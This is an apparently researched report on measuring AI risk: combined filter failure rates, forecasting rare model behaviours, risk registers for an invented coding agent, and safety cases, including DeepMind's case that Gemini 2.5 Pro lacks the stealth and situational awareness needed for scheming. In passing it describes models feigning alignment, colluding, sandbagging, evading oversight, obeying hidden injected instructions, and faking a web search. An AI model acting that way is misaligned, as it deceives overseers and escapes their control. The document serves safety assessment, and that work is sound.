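Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing. Testing each filter separately can't distinguish these cases. Until somebody demonstrates independence, Srivastava's rule is to assume only that the combined failure rate lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and the smaller of *a* and *b*, where *a* and *b* are the separate failure rates.

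Two filters can easily fail on the same attacks. Suppose one attack in ten is in a language that neither filter's designers paid much attention to. Each filter misses 82% of those attacks and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, 6.8% of all attacks get past both, almost seven times the 1% you would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates. An attacker who notices this will write only in the neglected language, and 67% of those attacks will get past both filters.

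The developer can avoid the assumption by sending attacks through both filters together and counting how many emerge. To support a combined rate of 1%, it needs about 300 attacks with none getting through. The developer can also measure what a safeguard contributes by running the same attacks with the safeguard on and off, though small samples support a smaller reduction than the raw rates suggest. In an example Srivastava invented, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The safeguard seems to reduce harm by a factor of 24, but he uses the cautious end of each interval and credits it with a factor of about 2.4.

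A second negative result from an equally good test lowers the probability from 2.3% to 0.5%, provided the two tests miss abilities for unrelated reasons. If both teams used the same inadequate tools, anything that hid the ability from the first team probably hid it from the second, and the probability stays above 2%. A different method of elicitation would be more useful to the developer than a repeat of the same test.

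In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how far this problem affects the techniques developers use to make models behave well. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if independent, and 10% of the time if perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a developer would be safer with a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

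Their method is to take seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and to argue for each pair whether the condition would defeat the technique. The conditions include:

- a sudden jump in AI capabilities
- a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals
- AI systems that collude with one another
- tasks that are as hard to check as they are to do
- alignment training that carries over badly to new situations

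Three techniques are easy to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, and the last two also vulnerable to the same sixth. A better pair might be debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only condition under which both clearly fail is bad generalisation from training.

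Dung and Mai measured no correlations. They call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are unsettled. For example, iterated amplification is not vulnerable to deception or collusion in their table, but they describe it as vulnerable to both in the text. Two techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, and the paper contains no estimate of how often each condition arises. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model. A developer could use the paper to decide which combinations of techniques to test, but not to put a combined failure rate in its risk register.

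### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each trial passed or failed. Recent methods try to learn more from each trial.

A model asked the same question twice may answer differently, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Of two queries that the model refused in testing, one may have a probability of one in a million and the other one in a thousand, yet a pass-or-fail test records both as passes.

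The researchers take the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and extrapolate from them to the worst query in a much larger set. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, they assume that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten queries. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>−3</sup>. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so one query in 10,000 should reach 10<sup>−1.5</sup>, or 3%, and one in 100,000 should reach 18%. A developer could have run all 1,000 test queries without seeing a failure, and still have grounds to expect that someone will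 find a query that works about one time in five.

To check the method, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the probability of one exact harmful sentence, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), though 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and searched them for a key ingredient, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

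These experiments used Claude models from 2024, and the larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, which would not be the case if attackers changed their approach after release.

Estimating an elicitation probability by brute force takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling instead. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, sample from the copy, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the copy. A harmful response that the copy is 1,000 times more likely to produce counts as one thousandth of a response. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

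Angell and colleagues' results also show how little a single trial per query can reveal. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Rewording a request had an even larger effect. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to one request for ways to spread xenophobia, but a 19% chance when the request was paraphrased. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack, and the researchers have not tried it on models that reason before answering.

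Another family of methods breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long response, one in ten of those produces a very long response, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one. The probability of an extremely long response is then one in a thousand, and testers can estimate each step from a modest sample. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this approach to study runaway responses with as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's internals. But their prompts come from an artificial random process, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

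Some estimators fail when the event is rare enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, while a method based on the model's internal activity tended to estimate too high. For a catastrophic harm, the overestimate is the safer error, and a zero from a search that found nothing should be recorded in the register as an abstention. Even collecting examples of rare behaviour to study is difficult. On *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, no earlier training method beat simply sampling until some examples appear and fine-tuning the model on them.

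*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of how often new models would misbehave with how often they did in real traffic after release. To make each forecast, the researchers had the new model write the next response in conversations that users had held with an earlier model, then counted how often it misbehaved. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the figures from real traffic, though they had updated their method after the model's release. The other comparisons were retrospective.

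Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and across three releases the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation overstates how good the forecasts were, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, where accuracy matters more.

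The method can't detect failures too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a more common behaviour, using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If the developer of the payment assistant had underestimated its rate of rogue payment attempts by the same factor, the expected loss with the confirmation step would be £2.1 million a year instead of £100,000.

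## When an evaluation retires a named risk

An upper limit on a failure rate can help settle a release decision only if somebody has tied it to a named risk and said beforehand how low it must be. Engineers record both in a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner, evidence, current level and status. They retire a risk, meaning they close its entry, when the evidence meets a criterion they set before collecting it. The US military and NASA have each published a detailed account of this method. Neither account was meant for AI, but a developer could follow the same steps for a coding agent, an AI system that edits customers' software and runs commands on their computers.

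### From a risk statement to a signed decision

The US Department of Defense's *RIO Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) is for managers who develop weapons and other equipment. (RIO stands for risk, issue and opportunity.) The process starts with a risk statement, such as "if this event happens, then this consequence follows", plus the cause if known. The statement should leave out any proposed solution.

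The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) asks for more detail about each risk: a present condition, a possible departure from the plan, the asset affected, the consequence, and the objective that would suffer. In one example, a component is highly susceptible to solar flares, a flare may make it fail, the spacecraft would then send and receive less data of poorer quality, and astronomers would learn less. The condition has to be a fact that someone else can check, which keeps the register from filling up with pure speculation.

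A risk statement for the coding agent might read, "The agent has permission to delete files on customers' computers. While clearing up after a task, it may delete work that the customer has not backed up, and the customer may lose days of work." "The agent needs more training on file deletion" is not a risk statement, because it prescribes a remedy without naming a harm.

A review board then decides whether the risk belongs in the register. In the Department of Defense's sample entry, the risk is that a project's many serious software defects might delay its operational testing. Its likelihood is 3 and its consequence is 4, both out of 5. The plan is to keep enough engineers on the project to fix the defects, which should lower the likelihood to 1 by a stated date. The consequence stays at 4 because a delay would be just as bad if it happened.

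Each entry also needs an owner. Dezfuli and colleagues make risk owners responsible for carrying out the plan and reporting progress. They have one accountable person sign off each major part of the work, so the owner is not the only judge of whether the work is finished.

The project can respond to a risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk, for example by releasing the coding agent without permission to delete files. It can transfer some of the risk, perhaps to an insurer. It can control the risk by making the harm less likely or less severe, as automatic backups would. Or it can accept the risk. For a risk that it decides to control, the Department of Defense recommends a burn-down plan, which managers prepare in six steps:

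1. Put the planned activities in order.
2. Give each one a specific, measurable result that will complete it.
3. Write down the likelihood and consequence expected after each activity.
4. Estimate when each will start and finish.
5. Add the activities to the project's main schedule.
6. Plot the risk level against time.

The resulting burn-down chart plots planned and actual risk levels as separate lines. In the guide's example, engineers worried about a drone's generator install more efficient magnets, improve the power output, and then fly the drone. Each activity has a test attached, and the planned line steps down as the activities finish. Some activities, such as meetings, don't lower the line because, according to the guide, only results reduce risk.

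Dezfuli and colleagues treat the planned line as a commitment that reviewers check at each project milestone. A new project may start with unacceptable risk and still be on track, as long as the risk falls on schedule. If it doesn't, the reviewers have reason to doubt the project before the launch date forces a decision.

According to the Department of Defense, a project that accepts a risk acknowledges that the event may happen and prepares for the consequences. Before accepting the risk, its managers should estimate the money and time they would need if the event happened, and they should keep monitoring the risk afterwards. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes a single person, rather than a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk.

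NASA's term "close" is broader than "retire". Dezfuli and colleagues allow a project to close a risk when its probability or consequence has become insignificant, when tracking it is no longer worth the resources, or when the event has already happened and become a problem to solve. An AI developer should record the last two cases separately from the first, since neither is evidence that the harm has become unlikely.

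### Matching requirements to tests

Engineers use a second document, the verification matrix, to link each requirement to the evidence that will show whether the product meets it. Each row contains a requirement, a method of checking it and a criterion for success. The method may be a test, an inspection, a demonstration or a calculation. For the water heater, a bench test could verify that the relief valve opens at the right pressure, and a plumber could inspect the pipe to confirm that it isn't blocked.

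A matrix for the coding agent might begin like this:

| Requirement: the agent rarely… | Test that verifies it | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| destroys customers' data | Clean-up tasks in copies of real projects | It deletes or overwrites a file outside the task |
| leaks credentials | Tasks in projects with planted passwords | A planted password appears in its code, logs or messages |
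| writes insecure code | Requests for new features | Security reviewers confirm a flaw that an attacker could use |
| obeys instructions hidden in documents | None | Not yet defined |

The developer also has to replace "rarely" with a number, such as 200 incidents per 100,000 tasks.

The gap in the last row is easy to miss in a list of test results, because a test that nobody ran has no result to list. The matrix also shows which tests verify none of the requirements. For example, customers may care that the agent solves 80% of a set of programming puzzles, but that score doesn't belong in the table.

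A full matrix shows only that the developer has a check for every requirement it wrote down. Engineers distinguish this kind of checking, called verification, from validation, which means checking whether the requirements match what people need. If nobody required the agent to avoid running up a customer's computing bill, the matrix could be complete without any test for that.

### Why a completed test or a pass is not enough

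A developer might close a risk in its register with the entry "credential evaluation completed", which would be true whether the agent leaked no passwords or all of them. A Department of Defense guide gives a similar phrase, "performing a test", as a bad example of an activity in a burn-down plan. The guide requires each activity to be clearly defined, objective and tied to a measurable outcome, and "performing a test" meets none of these conditions. In the guide's good example, a prototype circuit meets every performance threshold and its user approves the results.

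"The model passed" is better, but it leaves out most of what the risk owner needs, and it can be true even when the test revealed little about the named risk. The pass mark might have nothing to do with the risk tolerance. For example, a pass mark of 95% would allow 5,000 failures per 100,000 tasks. The test might be too small to support the limit the developer needs. The testers might have switched off the agent's permission to delete files, which made it unable to fail, or they might have used a version without the tools customers will have.

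*Risk Management*, a chapter by Conrow, Madachy and colleagues in an online reference work for systems engineers, describes a related mistake, the "Sea of Green", in which managers track progress on the plan instead of the risk. The indicators for budget, staffing and data gathering all turn green, but the risk hardly changes because the plan never addressed its cause. An AI developer could make this mistake by reporting that it has finished 38 of its 40 evaluations. Conrow and colleagues also warn that monitoring is much less useful when managers track only the level of risk over time. A burn-down chart alone has that weakness, so reviewers should also see the evidence for each step.

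### Five statuses

Neither guide has a set of labels that fits AI evaluations well. A developer could adapt their vocabulary into five statuses:

| Status | What the register must contain |
|---|---|
| Retired | Evidence that meets a criterion set beforehand |
| Reduced | Evidence that the risk has fallen from an earlier level, but not enough to meet the criterion |
| Accepted | A decision to proceed with the risk still open, signed by someone with the authority to make it |
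| Open | Relevant evidence that neither meets the criterion nor shows a reduction |
| Untested | No relevant evidence, and so no value for the risk |

Acceptance is a decision, while the other four statuses describe evidence. An accepted risk should therefore keep its evidence status, as in "accepted, untested". Otherwise readers could overlook that an accepted risk was never tested.

A risk is retired only if the evidence meets a criterion set beforehand. Suppose the limit for insecure code is 200 incidents per 100,000 tasks, but the evidence supports only an upper bound of 590. If a manager then raises the limit to 600 and marks the risk as retired, it is still open because she changed the criterion to fit the evidence. If she thinks 590 is tolerable, she can instead accept the risk, with her name recorded next to the decision.

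Suppose the agent leaks passwords in 3 of 300 tasks. Engineers add a filter, and it leaks them in 1 of another 300. The risk should stay open rather than be called reduced, because if the filter did nothing, chance alone would divide the four leaks at least this favourably about 31% of the time. If there had been 30 leaks before the filter and one after it, it would be right to call the risk reduced, even though one leak in 300 is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 1,600 per 100,000.

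NASA's standard requires one accountable person to accept a risk. If eight people approve a release after seeing a slide that lists hidden instructions as an untested risk, none of them has accepted the risk by that standard. If the release manager signs for it, the status becomes "accepted, untested", but she can't say how much risk she has accepted. She would also struggle to estimate the money and time an incident would require, as the Department of Defense asks.

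Results can also conflict. Suppose the developer's staff find no destructive commands in 3,000 tasks, and in the same week an outside red team finds an unusual request that makes the agent delete a project nearly every time. The first result alone meets the criterion, but the second is evidence that the 3,000 tasks left out something customers might ask for. The risk therefore stays open until the owner finds out how often customers make that request.

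In the last case, the developer tested the underlying model as a chatbot, and it ignored all 500 hidden instructions. This is mildly encouraging, but the chatbot could only write replies, while the coding agent can run commands. The test didn't measure whether the agent would act on a hidden instruction, so the right status is "untested".

### A register for the coding agent

No AI developer appears to publish a risk register or burn-down chart of this kind, though some may keep them privately. The entries here are therefore invented. In this example, the developer will retire a risk if it can show, with 95% confidence, that the agent causes at most 200 incidents per 100,000 tasks.

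| Named risk | Incidents in testing | Upper limit per 100,000 tasks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands | 0 in 3,000 | 100 | Retired |
| Leaked credentials | 0 in 300 | About 1,000 | Open |
| Insecure code | 6 in 2,000 | About 590 | Open |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | No trials | No value | Untested |

The developer has run three evaluations and retired one risk. In two of the three, the agent had a perfect record.

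Retiring the risk of destructive commands doesn't mean the agent will never run one. If customers give the agent a million tasks a year, the evidence is consistent with up to 1,000 incidents. Whether that is tolerable depends on the criterion, which the developer had to choose before the test. Using the same criterion for all four risks makes them easy to compare, but a real developer would probably want a stricter one for leaked credentials than for insecure code, which a customer's reviewers might catch.

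The credential test had too few tasks. A run of 1,500 new tasks without a leak would retire the risk, but an agent that leaks credentials at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing that run without one. In a test of 10,000 tasks, an agent could leak up to 12 times and still meet the criterion, and the same agent would have a 79% chance of passing. The larger test costs more but is less likely to fail an agent that meets the requirement.

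More testing probably won't retire the insecure-code risk. The six incidents in 2,000 tasks correspond to a rate of 300 per 100,000, already above the limit. The true rate could be below 200, but the developer would be relying on luck. It needs to change the agent, and its burn-down plan might look like this:

| Week | Activity | Result that completes it | Planned limit | Actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
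| 0 | Review code from 2,000 tasks | Reviewers have checked every task | None | 590 |
| 2 | Add a security scanner | It catches the six known flaws | 590 | 590 |
| 5 | Review code from 4,000 new tasks | Reviewers find at most three flaws | 190 | Pending |

The engineers chose the scanner with those six flaws in mind, so it does not justify lowering the residual risk estimate in week 2. Only the new tasks in week 5 can justify a reduction.

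The written plan also lets the engineers work out how good the scanner must be. If it halves the rate of insecure code, from 300 per 100,000 tasks to 150, the agent has only a 15% chance of passing the second review. If it cuts the rate to 50, the chance is 86%. Unless the engineers have reason to expect a sixfold reduction, they should look for a better scanner before paying reviewers to check 4,000 tasks.

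Hidden instructions need a test, and their risk needs a unit other than incidents per task. How often the agent encounters one depends on how many people plant them, which the developer can't measure before release. For intentional acts such as these, NASA recommends estimating a conditional likelihood, which here would be the chance that the agent obeys a hidden instruction once it reads one. If the agent obeys 2% of them, there will be 2 incidents per 100,000 tasks when one task in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, and 200 when one task in ten does. Whether the agent meets a limit on incidents per task would therefore depend on what attackers do, so the developer should instead set a limit on the share of hidden instructions that the agent obeys.

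The Department of Defense's likelihood scale would not work well for any of these risks. Its lowest level covers probabilities from 1% to 20%, and the chance of an incident in a single task is below that even for insecure code, at 0.3%. The chance of at least one insecure code incident in 100,000 tasks is nearly 100%, so the guide would class it as an "issue" to fix instead of a risk. The scale suits events that may happen once in the life of a project, so a developer is better off recording rates for events that recur across millions of tasks.

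### Where the engineering analogy strains

The planned line on a burn-down chart causes a more basic problem because it shows in advance how far the risk should fall. When engineers install better magnets in a drone's generator, the magnets reduce the risk and the test confirms it. Many AI evaluations don't change the system they test. They can show that the risk is lower than the developer thought, but the developer can't count on that result in advance.

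In the earlier example of a dangerous ability, a negative result lowered the probability from 10% to 2.3%, but there was also a 12.5% chance of a positive result, which would have raised it to 64%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is the original 10%. If a developer's estimates are consistent, testing won't lower its estimate of the risk on average. A developer that charts a planned drop in risk next to "run capability test" is therefore assuming the result will be negative.

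A developer could keep the planned line but label it as the level that a good result would support. The review of 4,000 tasks in the coding agent's plan works this way. Marking which activities change the system and which only measure it would also help, since a plan of only measurements has no step that makes the agent safer.

Even when an activity does change the system, AI developers have less basis for predicting its effect than hardware engineers do. A generator has a fixed design, so an engineer can calculate from its parts how much power stronger magnets will add. A model has no such separable parts, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledged, so a developer who finds six insecure pieces of code may be unable to say what in the model produced them or how often further training would prevent similar code.

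Conrow and colleagues list fixing each example of a problem as it turns up among the common mistakes in risk management. They call this "Band-Aid" treatment and advise engineers to address the root cause. The root cause of a water heater's failure may be a physical part, such as a seized valve, but for a model it may be unclear what would count as finding the cause.

The entries in an AI register also depend on each other more than the entries for a machine with separate parts. Dezfuli and colleagues warn that responding to one risk often shifts risk elsewhere, typically from safety to cost and schedule, and they want projects to judge all their burn-down schedules together. If the developer retrains its agent to write safer code, the new version might also treat passwords or files differently. The 3,000 clean tasks were evidence about the old version, so the developer may have to reopen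 a risk it had retired.

### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the usual practices of high-reliability engineering can't be applied directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that something equally rigorous is necessary. By AGI he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere, though he didn't work on the firm's high-reliability projects himself.

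He is replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said it was a serious mistake for people worried about extinction from AI to reject other fields' safety practices. Achiam wanted developers to write long specifications of how a system should behave in each area of use, including acceptable error rates.

In Byrnes's account, high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device should do and in what conditions. They understand the device well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its components. They then run tests to compare detailed measurements with those predictions. If a device passes but doesn't behave as predicted, there is something about it that the engineers don't understand.

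The coding agent's register contains no predictions, so the engineers would miss this kind of warning. Suppose they had expected ten destructive commands in 3,000 tasks and found none. The agent would meet the criterion, but they should find out why their prediction was wrong before relying on the result. Perhaps the agent is better than they thought, or perhaps the test tasks gave it no reason to delete anything. Adding a column for the predicted result would take almost no work.

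Byrnes thinks AGI cannot meet the first of these conditions. An AGI that ran a company would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought of, so nobody could write down in advance what it should do each day. But he thinks it would have to behave well the first time it had the chance to take power irreversibly, just as the solar probe had to work the first time it reached the sun. Engineers have practices for situations like this. He suggests the specification might have to concern the AGI's motives instead of its actions, and admits he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

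Byrnes answers two objections. The first is that developers need to specify only what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. He replies that a capable system that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the list, they would need only one entry, telling it not to do bad things. Either way, he argues, the difficulty is in making the system comply.

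The second objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn by trial and error. Byrnes replies that there will still be a large difference between a safe test and a world in which millions of AGIs can invent technologies and coordinate with each other. He compares the problem to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth of the size would not make the full-sized bomb safe to test.

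This reply is convincing only if the dangerous conditions can't be reproduced safely at a smaller scale. That may be true of a system able to seize power, but it is much less true of a coding agent that deletes the wrong file. Testers can give the agent a copy of a customer's project and let it fail as often as they like. They can also specify most of what it must not do.

Some of Byrnes's readers made similar points about current systems. One observed that AI companies already write large specifications of how their chatbots should behave, and that these specifications grow as the models become more capable. Another proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, much as engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that cars cause.

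Byrnes answered that this was like having a good plan for building cars as long as people drive them slowly on a warm, dry, indoor track. He accepts that developers may be able to make a language model 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but he doubts it would stay reliable in conditions unlike those of the test. The same doubt applies to the coding agent's retired risk, so its entry should describe the 3,000 tasks as well as give the number of failures. A customer whose project is much larger, or is in a programming language the testers never used, could then see that the limit of 100 incidents may not apply.

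## Safety cases: joining separate results into one argument

Even if the coding agent's developer carries out its burn-down plan and retires all four risks in the register, the release manager can't tell from the register whether the agent is safe enough to release. Each row shows only that one risk met one criterion. The register doesn't include a reason to think that these are the right four risks, or that an agent with all four at these levels is acceptable.

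Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, think developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, meaning that the systems do not pose unacceptable risk. Developers give that explanation in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The misuse calculation by Clymer and colleagues, which turned red-team hours into an annual figure, is the core of one such case.

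### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is the statement the developer wants to establish. It should name the system, the setting, the period and the level of harm. For the coding agent, it might read, "Over the next three months, version 3 of the agent, with permission to edit customers' files and run commands, will cause at most 700 incidents per 100,000 tasks."

Sub-claims are smaller statements that together support the top claim, and evidence supports the sub-claims. An inference is the step from sub-claims to the claim above them. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. All the figures here are invented.

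| Part | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Top claim | At most 700 incidents per 100,000 tasks |
| Sub-claims | At most 200 each from destructive commands, leaked credentials and insecure code, and at most 20 from hidden instructions |
| Evidence | Test results for each risk, and an estimate of how many tasks contain a hidden instruction |
| Inference | The four limits add up to 620, and all other incidents together come to no more than 80 |
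| Defeater | Attackers may plant more hidden instructions once the agent is popular |

Writing out the inference reveals assumptions that the register left out. Testing can show that the agent obeys at most 2% of the hidden instructions it reads. To conclude that this causes at most 20 incidents per 100,000 tasks, the developer must also assume that no more than one task in 100 contains a hidden instruction. If one task in ten does, the limit for this risk rises to 200 and the total to 800, so the top claim fails even though no row of the register has changed.

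Confidence also falls when the limits are combined. The method behind each limit has up to a 5% chance of producing one that is too low, so the chance that at least one of the four is too low could be as high as 20%. To keep the combined chance at 5%, the developer needs 98.75% confidence in each limit. At that level, the 3,000 clean tasks support a limit of 146 destructive commands per 100,000 tasks instead of 100. This is still below 200, so the risk stays retired, but a result that had only just met its criterion would now miss it.

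The inference also depends on the list of harms being complete. Nobody tested whether the agent runs up customers' computing bills, so the developer has to argue that this and all other unlisted harms add up to no more than 80 incidents. The safety case includes that claim, so a reviewer can point out that no evidence supports it. The gap was not visible in the register, which had no row for such harms.

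A defeater may affect any part of the case. If early customers report 300 deleted files per 100,000 tasks, their reports contradict a sub-claim. If the testers had switched off the agent's permission to delete files, the sub-claim could still be true, but the evidence for it is worthless. The developer can answer a defeater by providing new evidence or narrowing the top claim, for example to customers who don't let the agent read outside documents. If it can do neither, somebody has to decide whether to proceed despite the remaining doubt.

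### Assurance 2.0 and the doubts that remain

In 2021, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes its goal as "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Under this standard, a developer can't make up for a serious doubt about one sub-claim by collecting more evidence for another.

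The method relies on "theories", which are self-contained descriptions of particular ways of assuring safety, such as a statistical test or a design rule. A developer that uses a theory has to show that its conditions hold in the case at hand. The zero-failure bound would be one such theory, and its conditions are that the trials are independent and resemble actual use.

Assessors weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the earlier capability test, a negative result was 4.75 times as likely if the model lacked the dangerous ability (95%) as if it had it (20%). Poor elicitation reduced that ratio to about 1.4 (95% against 70%). Assessors do this separately for each claim, because a test result that strongly supports a narrow claim may barely support a broad one.

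Barrett and colleagues are stricter about leftover doubts than the five-status register, under which a manager could sign off on a risk that nobody had measured. They consider a safety-critical case incomplete until every remaining defeater is a residual doubt, meaning that somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted its risk. They also assess overall confidence last, since there is little point in being confident in an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow.

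### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published in 2025 by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developer does not share. Showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such goals would have been very hard, so the researchers argued that it lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. The case concerned use of the model inside the company.

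The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth here means a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness means its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, for example by working out what computer it is running on and what limits apply there. If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm.

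DeepMind supported the first premise by citing other researchers and its own analysis of threats. It reasoned that normal oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as skilled as those few to succeed. To support the second premise, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The tests were proxy tasks, meant to require the same abilities as real scheming without the danger.

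The design requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so the conclusion could still hold if the researchers were wrong about its stealth but right about its lack of awareness. This protection is weaker if one error affects both sets of tests, as with the two filters that missed the same attacks. For example, a model that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging) would seem to lack both abilities.

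### A review by six outsiders

Barrett's team had six members, from a governance programme run by Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from the non-profit SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Bloomfield is one of the authors, so the team's favourable account of Assurance 2.0 is not an independent test of it.

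The members first read DeepMind's paper separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then examined the scope and logic of the case, sketched the system it might apply to, and worked out four ways such a system could cause severe harm. Two members searched for flaws in the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment.

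The authors credit this structure with revealing important concerns. According to their appendix, though, many of the concerns were already in the notes from the first reading, and the members with the most relevant experience spotted the most, which makes the structure's contribution harder to judge. Everyone had studied the methods the week before, so the exercise can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of six informed people reading the paper closely.

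The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating a clear claim about inability and setting out its argument plainly. They called the evaluations thoughtful and commended the decision to publish them. They also found the paper more open than most public justifications for releasing advanced models, both about how much its conclusion depended on tests and about some of its own defeaters. They thought the gaps they found reflected the state of the field and were not peculiar to DeepMind.

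### What the case left undefined

DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm. In another 2025 paper, the company described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers answered that society has not agreed on a threshold, so the developer has to specify the scale of harm its case covers. They had to set their own threshold of a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Without a threshold, nobody can judge how strong the evidence needs to be.

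The reviewers also couldn't tell which system the safety case covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with tools, long-term memory and filters. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams at DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The paper didn't specify which teams would use the model, what they would use it for or who would check its work. These details determine how much damage a scheming model could do and whether the tests used the same configuration employees would use.

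The wording of the top claim also caused problems. The paper's abstract describes a model that passes the argument's tests as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. In the diagram of the argument, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The second version omits "almost certainly" and doesn't mention scheming, so it seems to also cover harm from a person misusing the model or from the model making a mistake. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broader version deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

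DeepMind acknowledged several reasons to doubt its case but still expected it to hold for the near future. The reviewers inferred that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable, but the paper gave no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. The reviewers concluded that they could not assess the residual risk or the right level of confidence. In the register, these doubts would be listed as open, with no signature from anyone accepting them.

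### Does severe harm require stealth?

The most direct challenge to the argument is to its first premise, which assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, may have cost the UK economy as much as £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got through the ordinary controls on a system where mistakes were very costly, without anyone needing to hide it.

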